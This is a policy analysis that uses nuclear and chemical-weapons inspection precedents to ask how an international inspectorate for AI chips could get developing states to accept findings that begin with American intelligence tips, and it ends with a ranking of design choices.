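The states that negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva between 1994 and 1996 disagreed about what evidence could justify an inspection. The United States wanted to use its national technical means, such as satellites and seismic sensors, as well as the treaty's own monitoring stations. China wanted to allow only evidence from the stations. Few countries had such satellites, and those that did could choose which pictures to show. China feared that the phrase "national technical means" would become a cover for spying. Pakistan, Iran and India had similar worries, but India's main objections to the treaty were that it set no timetable for nuclear disarmament and could not take effect unless India ratified it.

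The negotiators also disagreed about how the treaty's 51-member Executive Council should approve inspections. Several Western governments wanted a request to go ahead unless the Council voted to stop it. China wanted two thirds of the Council to vote in favour first. A draft from the chair of the talks in June 1996 required a simple majority, or 26 votes. In August the United States and China settled on 30 votes.

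Most developing states had little part in that bargain. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) describes the five recognised nuclear powers making deals with each other on verification while non-aligned states tried to influence the preamble. Those states did have a say in the Council's membership. The nuclear powers and some others wanted a formula that would guarantee them seats, while Japan and the non-aligned group rejected permanent seats. The final text gives every region a fixed share of the seats and no country a permanent one.

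The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) lets a government base a request for an on-site inspection on data from the monitoring stations, on "relevant technical information" from national technical means, or on both. The government must have obtained any information from national technical means in a way that complies with international law, including respect for the sovereignty of states. Because the information must be technical, a satellite picture qualifies but a report from an agent apparently does not. When China signed, it declared that it opposed any use of espionage or human intelligence that infringed its sovereignty. Iran declared when it signed that national technical means did not include espionage or human intelligence, and that states should phase out national technical means as the monitoring network improved.

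Once a request arrives, the accused state has 72 hours to explain itself and the Council has 96 hours to decide. Inspectors would reach the country within six days of the request and could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. They would need another vote to drill. A majority of the Council could end the inspection after the inspectors' first progress report. If the Council found the request frivolous or abusive, it could charge the accuser for the preparations and suspend the accuser's right to make more requests.

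The 30-vote rule gives developing states a good deal of control. European and North American states hold 17 of the 51 seats. Even if all of them supported a request, it would still need 13 votes from the other 34 members. Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea could supply at most five of those, so at least eight developing states would have to vote yes. An abstention would have the same effect as a no vote, unlike on the IAEA's board.

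Every member also has a right to all the data from the monitoring stations, which partly answers the complaint that only rich countries can watch for nuclear tests. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) reports that 20 stations detected North Korea's small nuclear test in 2006, when the network was only 60% complete. With this data, the government of Ghana or Peru can have its own scientists examine the signals behind an accusation, though it can't check an American satellite picture in the same way.

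The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to three, with India, Bhutan and Libya against. Pakistan and Iran voted for it. But China and Iran have never ratified it, and India and Pakistan have not signed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. The concessions on intelligence were evidently not enough to persuade these four states to join, although their reasons for staying out mostly concern their own and their rivals' nuclear weapons. The United States has not ratified the treaty either.

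No state can request an inspection, at Lop Nur or anywhere else, until the treaty takes effect. Inspectors have practised in the field, and Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) noted that another exercise was due in 2025. It added that the procedure for states to ask each other for explanations had received far less attention.

### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

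The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states much less control over whether inspectors come. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The accuser must supply "all appropriate information on the basis of which a concern has arisen". The convention does not restrict where that information comes from, so a spy's report would qualify.

The United States had proposed inspections of this kind in 1984. China and a number of developing states, including India, Iran and Pakistan, feared that an accuser would use them to look inside military bases and factories unrelated to chemical weapons. They wanted stronger protection against abuse, and China wanted the Executive Council to approve each request. By 1991 the United States was worried about its own secret sites and suggested giving the inspected state more time and more say over access.

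Under the compromise negotiators reached in 1992, the inspection goes ahead automatically unless three quarters of the Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. They can do so only if they think the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. Western states hold ten seats, so an inspection requested by the United States would go ahead if they and only one other member withheld their votes.

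The worried states got most of their protection at the site. The accused state cannot refuse the inspection, but it can cover equipment, remove sensitive papers, log off its computers and let inspectors into only a random selection of rooms. It must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hides is unrelated to chemical weapons. It can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors land to let them inside the perimeter, and the inspectors then have 84 hours to finish unless it agrees to more. The Council reviews their report and can consider making an abusive accuser pay.

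Almost every country has joined the convention on these terms, including China, India, Iran and Pakistan. On paper, this is the strongest evidence that developing states can accept inspections that begin with another country's intelligence.

No government has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. At the convention's first review conference, in 2003, the United States publicly accused Iran of stockpiling chemical weapons but did not request an inspection.

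Governments rarely explain why they have not requested an inspection, so the reasons are partly guesswork. The accuser would have to reveal some of what it knows. If inspectors found nothing, perhaps because the accused had used its 108 hours to hide evidence, the accuser would look foolish and the accused could claim innocence. The first request would also look more hostile with each year that passes without one. The accused might demand an inspection in return. The United States has prepared for that with its 1998 law implementing the convention, which lets the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security.

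Developing states have therefore never had to decide whether to stop a challenge inspection, and how they would react is uncertain. China accepted the rule too, but might not have if it had expected Washington to use it often.

### The IAEA's "state-level concept"

The third dispute was about information that inspectors were already using. IAEA staff told their board in 1991 that they were using intelligence from member states. In 1993 they showed it American satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, and the board called on North Korea to let inspectors in.

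Twenty years later the agency was changing how it planned its ordinary inspections. It had traditionally based their number and intensity on the type of facility. Under the "state-level concept" it would look at a country's nuclear activities as a whole and concentrate on the ways that country might plausibly make a bomb. In September 2012 the agency's General Conference, in which every member has a vote, asked the staff to explain the concept. Their explanation, in August 2013, prompted more questions. Arms Control Law's *VERTIC Paper on the IAEA GC Safeguards Resolution* (2013) reports that many states then objected to mentioning the concept in that year's resolution on inspections.

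Russia was the most persistent critic. Its representative complained that the staff would now decide how often to inspect each state using all available information, including material from third parties (Berdennikov (2014), in *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov*). A government could reasonably fear that a rival's tips would bring it more inspections year after year, without anyone making an accusation it could answer.

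The staff held six technical meetings with member states between January and July 2014 and then issued a second, much longer explanation, the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). It describes third-party information as whatever a state or anyone else volunteers about another state, including intelligence, and states that this is a very small part of the information the agency has. By comparison, governments send in about 700,000 accounting entries on their own nuclear material every year. The document also states that some tips had turned out not to be credible.

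The document says that technical experts first assess whether a tip is credible and accurate. A group of country specialists then compares it with everything else the agency knows, and a separate committee reviews the group's work. If a question remains, the agency always begins by asking the state concerned. The document also commits staff not to act on any information without thorough analysis.

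Developing states pressed for more when the General Conference met that September. The IAEA's *Record of the Fourth Meeting* (2015) shows that Brazil proposed writing a list of the staff's assurances into the resolution. One item would have defined the information the agency could use: it had to be relevant to a state's inspection agreement. Argentina still had technical and legal concerns and thought some Russian amendments might help. Egypt wanted the resolution to be more specific about the assurances, and Algeria supported a Brazilian paragraph that tied inspections strictly to what each state had signed. South Africa was more satisfied and described the assurances as important.

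Russia wanted to go further. It proposed that in some disputed cases the staff should have to defend the information behind their conclusions in an open discussion of the board, so that nobody could introduce "unverified or deliberately slanderous information". The Americans replied that this seemed to go beyond anything the board had discussed. An intelligence service would probably have stopped sending tips if the staff had been required to discuss them in front of 35 governments.

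No speaker at that meeting proposed a ban on outside information, and the resolution that the conference adopted two days later did not contain one. The French text of the resolution, the IAEA's *Renforcement de l'efficacité et amélioration de l'efficience des garanties de l'Agence* (2014), lists five assurances. The new approach would create no new rights or obligations, and would apply to all states within the limits of their agreements. It would not be a way to get the extra access that some states grant under a voluntary agreement called the additional protocol. The agency's staff would consult each state closely, and would use information only to check compliance with that state's agreement. The resolution does not include Russia's proposal for an open debate. Another paragraph invites governments to cooperate with the agency's work on nuclear trade information, which often comes from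 one state reporting on another's attempted purchases.

The critics had gained a little more by 2024. The 2014 text told the agency to use impartial and technical methods. The agency now also had to use "rigorously reviewed and validated information" and assess outside material for accuracy and credibility, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the effectiveness and improving the efficiency of Agency safeguards* (2024). In both versions, the staff decide whether a tip is good enough, and the accused state has no right to see it. The Non-Aligned Movement had asked for such access in the Iran and Syria cases, also without success.

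This settlement has been used more than the rules in the two treaties. The agency had tailored plans for 53 states in 2014 and has since extended the approach to others. Lately the conference has had trouble reaffirming it. The IAEA's (2025) list of that year's resolutions includes none on strengthening inspections, and Russia's mission in Vienna told the news agency RIA Novosti (2026) that the conference adopted none of its five usual resolutions in September 2026. These failures came after the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites and may have had little to do with tips. The staff's report to the 2025 conference still cited the 2014 explanation.

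### The vote on naming culprits

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, had confirmed several chemical attacks in Syria by 2018. Its inspectors could confirm a chemical attack but had no mandate to identify the attacker. A joint investigation with the UN did name attackers, usually Syrian government forces, until Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017, as The Trench recounts.

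Britain proposed letting the OPCW's staff assign blame for chemical attacks. Eleven states, none of them developing, asked for a special session of all the members, and more than 64 members approved the request (Sanders-Zakre 2018, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*). Russia, Syria and Iran argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention did not give the staff this power and that only the Security Council could assign blame.

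Russia and China offered a rival draft, then withdrew it in favour of one from Burundi. Belarus, Burundi, Iran, Kazakhstan and Venezuela also proposed amendments to the British text. None of their amendments received more than 23 votes.

The members adopted the British proposal on 27 June 2018 by 82 votes to 24, well above the two-thirds majority it needed. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) names the countries on each side. Sorting them by region gives the following result.

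| Region | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 7 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 10 | 3 |
| Middle East | 6 | 2 |
| Pacific islands | 7 | 0 |
| Other developing states in Asia | 1 | 10 |
| Rest of the world | 49 | 2 |
| Total | 82 | 24 |

Ghana, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru and Saudi Arabia were among the 33 developing states that voted in favour. The 22 that voted against included China, India, the Philippines, South Africa and Vietnam. Singapore was the only developing state in South, Central, South-East or East Asia to vote in favour.

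SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, counts 26 abstentions. The official record does not name the countries that abstained, but it lists no yes or no vote for 46 of the 152 countries at the session. All but three of those 46 (Azerbaijan, the Holy See and Serbia) are developing states, so at least 23 of the abstentions must have come from developing states. Of the 98 developing states that attended, about a third voted yes, just over a fifth voted no, and the rest, including Argentina, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, abstained or did not vote.

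Some governments were willing to discuss the problem but not to give the staff the new power. Botswana, Kazakhstan, Uganda and Uzbekistan voted for the session's agenda, which passed by 98 votes to nine, and the next day voted against the decision. India opposed all five amendments to the British text before voting against the text itself, so it was not simply following Russia.

The decision gave the staff narrower powers than its critics feared. In Syria, they could try to identify attackers only where the OPCW had already found that chemical weapons were used or probably used, or where the joint UN investigation had left a case unfinished. Elsewhere, they could help only if a government investigating an attack on its own territory asked them to. The Moscow Times (2018) reported in November that members had rejected, by 82 votes to 30, a further draft backed by Russia that sought to restrict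 the new investigators.

In April 2021 the investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chemical weapon on the town of Saraqib three years earlier. Members then voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*. Nine fewer states voted no than in 2018, and eight more abstained. Some states may have found it harder to defend Syria after investigators had named it than to oppose the investigators' powers in general. The totals may also have changed because different countries attended.

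### Who controls what happens next

In the first three settlements, states accepted outside intelligence as a reason to investigate but kept some control over what happened next. Under the test-ban treaty, they would vote before inspectors were sent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, they can do little to prevent an inspection, but the accused state can limit what inspectors see, and the Council considers the result. At the IAEA, the staff decide whether to pursue a tip, and the board decides whether a state has broken its agreement.

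The 2018 decision fits this pattern only partly. Members kept control over punishment, since Syria lost its voting rights only after a second vote. But they gave up control over accusations, because OPCW staff could now name a government without anyone's permission. More developing states supported the decision than opposed it, though the largest group did neither. Their hesitation is poor evidence that they distrust foreign intelligence, because the dispute was mainly about whether international officials should be able to blame a state.

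An AI inspectorate that announced its own finding against China would be asking for the power that divided developing states in 2018, and some of them might object to that even if they had no objection to the tip. They might more easily accept an inspectorate that reported only what it had counted and left the board to decide whether China had broken the agreement.

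## Which design choices would do most to win acceptance?

An AI inspectorate would do most to win over sceptical governments by checking each tip with evidence that no American agency had collected or handled. Other rules could help, mostly by making that evidence easier to get or believe. Nobody has tried any of these measures on AI chips, so judging them means drawing on nuclear inspections and on how developing states behaved in earlier disputes.

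### What could inspectors find at the inland site?

The hidden site's 20,000 H100 chips would draw about 20 to 30 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts, which implies about 20 for the site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) allows more for servers and switches, which would raise the total to 30. In *Google Omaha*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that a working data centre runs the equivalent of 199,000 H100s on 237 megawatts. At that rate, 20,000 chips would need about 24 megawatts.

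All this electricity becomes heat, and removing it takes bulky equipment outside the building. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that this equipment makes large sites discoverable. The hub's pictures come partly from Airbus and Europe's Sentinel satellites, so a government that distrusted American satellites could still look for itself. A building for 10,000 chips could be as small as 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. They also cite a test in which image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below that size.

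China could therefore split the chips among 20 buildings, each with chillers like a hospital's, or put them in a factory or underground. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state made that kind of effort, nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The seabed is a less likely hiding place because the chips need constant attention. Meta's Llama 3 training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, and Teague and colleagues argue that hands-on repairs would be a severe obstacle under water. At the same rate per chip, a run on 20,000 chips would have nine or ten interruptions a day. The site would need spare parts and technicians, whom inspectors could interview.

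Heat images would not prove what the machines were doing. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* includes a commercial heat image of a Texas site at a resolution of 3.5 metres, but that site mines bitcoin, and a hidden AI cluster might look much the same. Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may leave analysts "in the dark about who uses it".

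Inside the building, inspectors could count the chips and read their serial numbers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, but the records still have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, and they think about a million might stay unaccounted for after a more thorough search. The 20,000 hidden chips would be 2% of that million, so inspectors could not detect them from gaps in the records. They could, however, trace a serial number from a rack in the building to a buyer and a delivery date.

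| Evidence | What it could show | Who could check it | How China could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures | Heavy cooling equipment on a small building | Any member that buys images | Build underground or inside a factory |
| Heat images | Machines running day and night | Any member that buys images | Say that the site mines bitcoin |
| Electricity records | A steady load of 20 to 30 megawatts | Inspectors, if the Chinese utility cooperates | Generate power on site |
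| Chip count and serial numbers | How many chips there are and who bought them | Inspectors on site, then chip makers and customs offices | Move the chips or remove the markings |
| Network traffic | Whether the chips are training one model together | Inspectors with devices inside the building | Encrypt the traffic or stop the work |

The evidence that any member could check for itself is the least conclusive. A chip count would be far more convincing, but a government such as Ghana's or Peru's would have to trust the inspectors' count. Network traffic is even harder to use. Baker and colleagues note that a tap is useful only if the data is unencrypted or the operator shares the key.

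### How far should the evidence change a government's mind?

A government willing to put numbers on its doubts can get the answer from Bayes' rule. It starts with the odds that China is guilty and multiplies them by how likely the new evidence would be if China were guilty, divided by how likely it would be if China were innocent.

Suppose two governments both begin by thinking there is a 5% chance that China has a hidden site, or odds of 1 to 19. The sceptical government thinks Washington is three times as likely to send such a tip if China is guilty as if it is innocent, so the tip raises its odds to 3 to 19, or 14%. The trusting government thinks Washington is ten times as likely, so its estimate rises to 34%. So far they disagree a good deal, and neither thinks China is probably guilty.

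The inspectors then report their own evidence, which is 100 times more likely if China is guilty than if it is innocent. The sceptic's odds of guilt become 300 to 19, a 94% chance, and the trusting government's become 1,000 to 19, a 98% chance, so their disagreement about American intelligence hardly matters any more.

This works only if the sceptic believes that Washington did not influence the inspectors' evidence. Suppose the evidence is certain to appear if China is guilty and has a 1% chance of appearing by honest error if China is innocent. Suppose the sceptic also sees a 20% chance that Washington has arranged for the evidence to look incriminating either way, perhaps by supplying false sales records or recruiting an inspector. The chance of seeing this evidence if China is innocent is then 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.01), or about 21%. The evidence is therefore only about 4.8 times as likely if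 China is guilty as if it is innocent, compared with 100 times if the sceptic had no suspicion of Washington.

| Stage | Sceptical government | Trusting government |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tip | 5% | 5% |
| After the American tip | 14% | 34% |
| After independent evidence | 94% | 98% |
| After the same evidence, if the government suspects that Washington shaped it | 43% (one-in-five suspicion) | 96% (one-in-100 suspicion) |

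Better instruments would do little to persuade the sceptic. Even if the inspectors never made an honest mistake, the ratio would still be only 5, and the sceptic's confidence would reach 44%. To raise it to 90%, the inspectorate would have to reduce the sceptic's suspicion of American interference to below 1%. After a certain point, an inspectorate gains more from showing who handled the evidence than from buying more accurate sensors.

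The numbers are invented, and real governments do not calculate like this or have to vote for what they believe. But the example shows why an ally's confirmation adds so little when it rests on the same American source. It also shows how delay can make an inspection less informative. If there was an even chance that a guilty China would have emptied the building before the inspectors arrived, finding it empty would lower the trusting government's estimate only from 34% to 21%.

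### Should a tip ever count as evidence?

The simplest rule would let inspectors use an American tip to open an inquiry and decide where to look, but require them to justify any finding entirely from what they had seen, measured or obtained from someone else.

A rule that findings must rest on independent evidence alone would make them only slightly less persuasive. A government that gave the tip no weight would still go from 5% to 84% confidence in the finding because of the independent evidence. The rule would also spare governments an argument about the CIA, since they could vote for the finding without taking a view on the tip. The IAEA board did something similar with Iran when its resolutions relied on uranium particles and left out the Israeli archive that had helped inspectors find them.

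The drawback is that some real violations would go unpunished. If China moved the chips before the inspectors arrived, the inspectors could not make a finding, however good the American evidence was. They could still report being refused entry, because they would have witnessed that themselves.

Tips would also influence where inspectors went. If every special inspection followed an American tip, the inspectorate could treat each site fairly and still spend nearly all its time in China. The inspectorate could mix these visits with randomly chosen ones, so that an inspection did not amount to an accusation. This would also help protect American sources, because China could not be sure that a tip had prompted the visit.

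Someone also has to approve an unwelcome inspection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests international search warrants, which might need approval from an international judge whom the host country had agreed to. A judge could read a secret tip that Washington would not show to 35 governments. But China might refuse to agree to any judge, so states would have to appoint judges when they set up the inspectorate.

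### Can an inspectorate keep secrets and still persuade its members?

Intelligence services and inspectorates need each other. Acton (2014) argues in *International Verification and Intelligence* that intelligence services are better at finding the first signs of cheating, and that inspectors have the legitimacy to go in and confirm or disprove them. But a service that shares its intelligence may lose the source.

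Washington would face what the American political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call the disclosure dilemma. If it published an intercepted call, China would change how it communicates. If it published only its conclusion, without the sensitive details, other governments could not test the claim and would have good reason to suspect manipulation. It could show the raw material to close friends, but it has to persuade other governments. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson give the example of an American government that would trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence on a nuclear case but needs the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

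Carnegie and Carson (2017), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, propose that an international body receive secret intelligence, protect it, have its own experts test it, and tell members what the experts concluded. To see whether this works, they collected new data on intelligence sharing with the IAEA and examined every case of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the agency got better at protecting intelligence, governments gave it more, and there were fewer nuclear violations. *Nuclear Proliferation* (Carnegie and Carson, 2020), a later version of the research, reports fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

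The first result is easier to believe than the second. The research compares the years before and after the reforms, which the end of the Cold War helped make possible, and many other changes at that time could have led governments to give up nuclear projects. The evidence also has a gap for an AI inspectorate, because the headline results cover whether states shared intelligence and broke the rules, but not whether sceptical members believed the agency.

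Secrecy could easily make acceptance harder to win. A government that cannot see a tip has to trust the people who can, and Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that this is in tension with the ideal of openness. They also describe a way around much of the problem. When a tip leads inspectors to collect new information, the inspectors can share that information with everyone and keep the tip secret. A record of rejecting bad tips also helps. ElBaradei's exposure of the Niger documents as forgeries probably did more than anything else to improve the IAEA's reputation with developing states.

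An AI inspectorate's vault would be vulnerable to hacking. A member of staff at one international organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expect a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. China, the accused state here, has some of the world's best hackers. American agencies would probably assume that China could read whatever they sent, and so would withhold their most sensitive sources, which is another reason not to base a finding on tips.

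Governments that send tips can also damage the process. In 2012, officials from a country critical of Iran's nuclear programme leaked a document to the Associated Press to strengthen the case against Iran, according to Carnegie Endowment (2012). An inspectorate could ask governments to keep quiet about a tip until inspectors had checked it. It could not force them to, but it could say so publicly if they did not comply.

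### Who should collect the evidence?

If suspicion of American interference keeps the sceptic at 43%, the most direct remedy is to have people the sceptic trusts collect and analyse the evidence. A Brazilian or Indonesian inspector who had counted the chips could brief officials at home and answer questions they would be embarrassed to ask an American. Carnegie and Carson note that international organisations already pay attention to the nationality of their staff for this reason. It is encouraging that scientists from developing countries were willing to sign the report on the origins of COVID-19.

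The location of laboratories also matters. Around 2009, nearly all the outside laboratories in the IAEA's network were in Western countries, although Brazil and China had applied to join. The AI equivalent would be a small, secure computing cluster where specialists re-run part of a training run. Putting one in India and another in Kenya would let two teams check the same data separately. If both got the same answer, it would be hard to claim that Washington had dictated the result.

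Giving developing states more board seats would do less to win their acceptance. They already hold about half the seats on a board like the IAEA's, and adding more would increase their control over votes without giving them better reason to believe the evidence.

The main drawback of a more varied staff is weaker security. Each additional person who can read a tip is someone China might recruit, and American agencies would share less if they thought too many people had access. The inspectorate could reduce this problem by letting only a handful of vetted people handle tips while a much larger and more international group counted chips. Training would also take years, because few specialists know how to inspect an AI data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise that could start sooner, in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews.

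The body should also receive tips from more than one government. Carnegie and Carson point out that governments have an incentive to report their rivals and shield their friends, so a body that relied mainly on American tips would learn a lot about China and very little about American companies or the countries that host them. If it followed up Chinese tips about a data centre in Texas on the same terms as American tips, a developing state could see that the rules applied to both powers. India and Pakistan, which Carnegie and Carson count among the states with strong intelligence services, could also send tips.

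China might respond to the first American tip by sending dozens of worthless ones. The inspectorate would need a minimum standard for tips, such as a specific place and a reason to suspect it, and might have to limit how many visits one government could request in a year. Getting the United States to admit foreign inspectors to American sites on the basis of Chinese intelligence would be harder. If Washington refused, it would struggle to explain why China should admit inspectors on the basis of American intelligence.

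### What should members be able to see?

Every member should receive the same data from the inspectors' own work. If only the large states saw the power readings and photographs, a small state would again have to choose between Washington's account and Beijing's. The test-ban treaty's monitoring network already shares its data this way. The accused state should also be able to see and challenge all of this evidence, though not the tip itself.

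Members could have equal access without having complete access. AI companies will not let inspectors hand a model or its training code to more than a hundred governments. Baker and colleagues describe tests that could run on secret material and report only whether it complied. All members could receive that result and the chip count, but most would still need help to judge whether the test was good.

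Openness could also lead more states to cheat. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken an international rule, because other states learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by it. If members read every month about unexplained chips in several countries, some might start hiding their own. It would be safer to give members the data privately and publish only settled findings, though some of the private data would still leak.

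An inspectorate could also publish how often each government's tips proved right. The sceptical and trusting governments could then base their ratios of 3 and 10 on that record instead of instinct, and Washington would have a reason not to send weak tips.

A published record of how often inspectors confirmed American tips would be too short to mean much for a long time. If they had confirmed eight of ten, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. Many cases would never have a clear result, as some American officials believe happened with the Yinhe, and somebody would have to decide whether an empty building counted against the accuser. With so few tips, the record could also help China work out which source had led to which inspection. An annual total of tips confirmed, rejected or left unresolved, without naming the governments, would keep some of the benefit and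 expose much less.

### What would members fear, and what would they get?

Some governments would worry about an inspectorate that lists the locations of everyone's AI chips. Officials who remember how soon Israel bombed Iran after the IAEA board's June 2025 finding may wonder whether the list could also be used to choose targets. The worry is reasonable because, as Teague and colleagues note, plans to deter a rival from building dangerous AI also depend on knowing where its computers are.

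States could agree never to use inspection data for military targeting. That promise would be easy to write down, and a cautious government could cite it at home. But an air force that had learned a site's location would still know it, and an attacker could say that it had found the site by itself. In the case of the 20,000 chips this would be true, since Washington knew about the building first. Keeping floor plans and exact locations inside the inspectorate would protect members better than the promise alone, but would give them less data to check. Baker and colleagues are fairly relaxed about the danger, pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar risk. Most developing states have no nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so the comparison may not reassure them.

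Help with chip records would be more useful, especially to a government like Malaysia's, which has asked Washington for a list of importers. The inspectorate could give governments software for a register of imports, train customs officers to record serial numbers and pay for a few staff. This would cost little compared with the chips, and the G77 keeps asking for this kind of practical help.

The register would also improve the evidence. If inspectors found an H100 at the inland site, they would first ask Nvidia who had bought it. A sceptic could object that Nvidia is an American company under American pressure. A Malaysian customs record showing the same serial number would be much harder to dismiss, because Washington had not written it. The register would not help if the chips had gone directly from a factory to China or if China had made them itself. Some governments would also see it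 as American export control under another name, so the inspectorate, not the US Commerce Department, would have to run the programme.

Access to computing power is the most expensive choice. At the cost per chip that Epoch AI estimates for Google's Omaha site, a shared data centre with 20,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $900 million, nearly a third of the fund that Guterres proposed.

Sharing access to AI would give governments a good reason to join the agreement and something to lose if it collapsed. It would do little to convince them that China was guilty, and it might make their votes look bought unless every member in good standing got the same access however it voted. Spreading chips among members would also make inspection harder, because Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors' work is easier when chips are concentrated in few countries. Members could instead use a few monitored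 data centres remotely. Baker and colleagues note that the same verification tools could confirm that a country was getting the AI model it had been promised.

### Can rules overcome power politics?

A sceptic could reply that these design choices won't matter, because governments will vote according to their loans, trade and fear of Beijing. The vote on Xinjiang, where the evidence came from a UN office, supports this view.

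Good rules would not have changed Cuba's earlier vote and will not change its vote on AI chips. The governments that matter are those with no strong commitment either way. If the earlier forecast is roughly right, a confirmed chip count would win about five or six more yes votes than an uncorroborated tip. The rules would account for only part of that difference, but inspectors could hardly produce the count without them.

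Rules can also leave fewer opportunities to pressure governments. If the staff or a judge can open an inquiry, there is no board vote for Beijing to lobby against until the inspectors have finished. A government that wants to vote yes can then say that it is only accepting the inspectors' count.

The objection applies more strongly to Washington. No rule can oblige an intelligence service to share what it knows, so American officials could send a tip the week before trade talks and withhold another about an ally. Carnegie and Carson describe this discretion as a subtle form of power that even a well-designed body leaves in place. Chinese tips would offset it a little, but random inspections would do more because they do not depend on any country's intelligence service.

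Powerful states also have to agree to the rules. International bodies are hard to reform, and Carnegie and Carson find that big changes tend to follow shocks such as the end of the Cold War. The best time to settle how inspectors will treat tips is therefore before any state has been accused. Once the United States has named a building in China, each side will judge every proposed rule by whether it helps them in that case.

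### Which choices should come first?

The ranking below is based mainly on how much more willing each choice would make a sceptical government to accept a finding against China, and secondarily on cost. The ranking is a judgement, and the choices in the middle are close.

| Rank | Choice | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence from sensors, chip records and inspections that the inspectorate controls | Takes the sceptic in the example from 14% to 94% |
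| 2 | Tips can open an inquiry but never support a finding | Almost free, and lets governments ignore the source |
| 3 | Staff and laboratories from developing states | Reduces the suspicion that Washington shaped the evidence |
| 4 | Tips from China and others, including about American sites | Shows that the rules apply to both powers |
| 5 | Help with chip record-keeping | Cheap, and produces records that Washington did not write |
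| 6 | The same inspection data for every member | Lets governments check the work, if they have the experts |
| 7 | Access to computing power | A strong reason to join but a weak reason to believe a finding |
| 8 | A ban on using inspection data for military targeting | Answers a real fear with a promise that nobody can enforce |
| 9 | Published accuracy of each state's tips | Too few cases to be informative, and may expose sources |

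Independent evidence would do most to win acceptance, even though it is expensive and much of the technology is unfinished, because a rule against relying on tips would be worthless if inspectors had no other evidence. Hiring staff from developing states would do more than giving every state equal access to data, because most foreign ministries have nobody who can interpret a power reading and would ask someone they trusted to explain it.

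If the goal were instead to get 150 countries to sign an agreement, access to computing power would probably rank first, and help with record-keeping would also move up. A government that does not join has no obligation to open its customs files and no vote on the finding.
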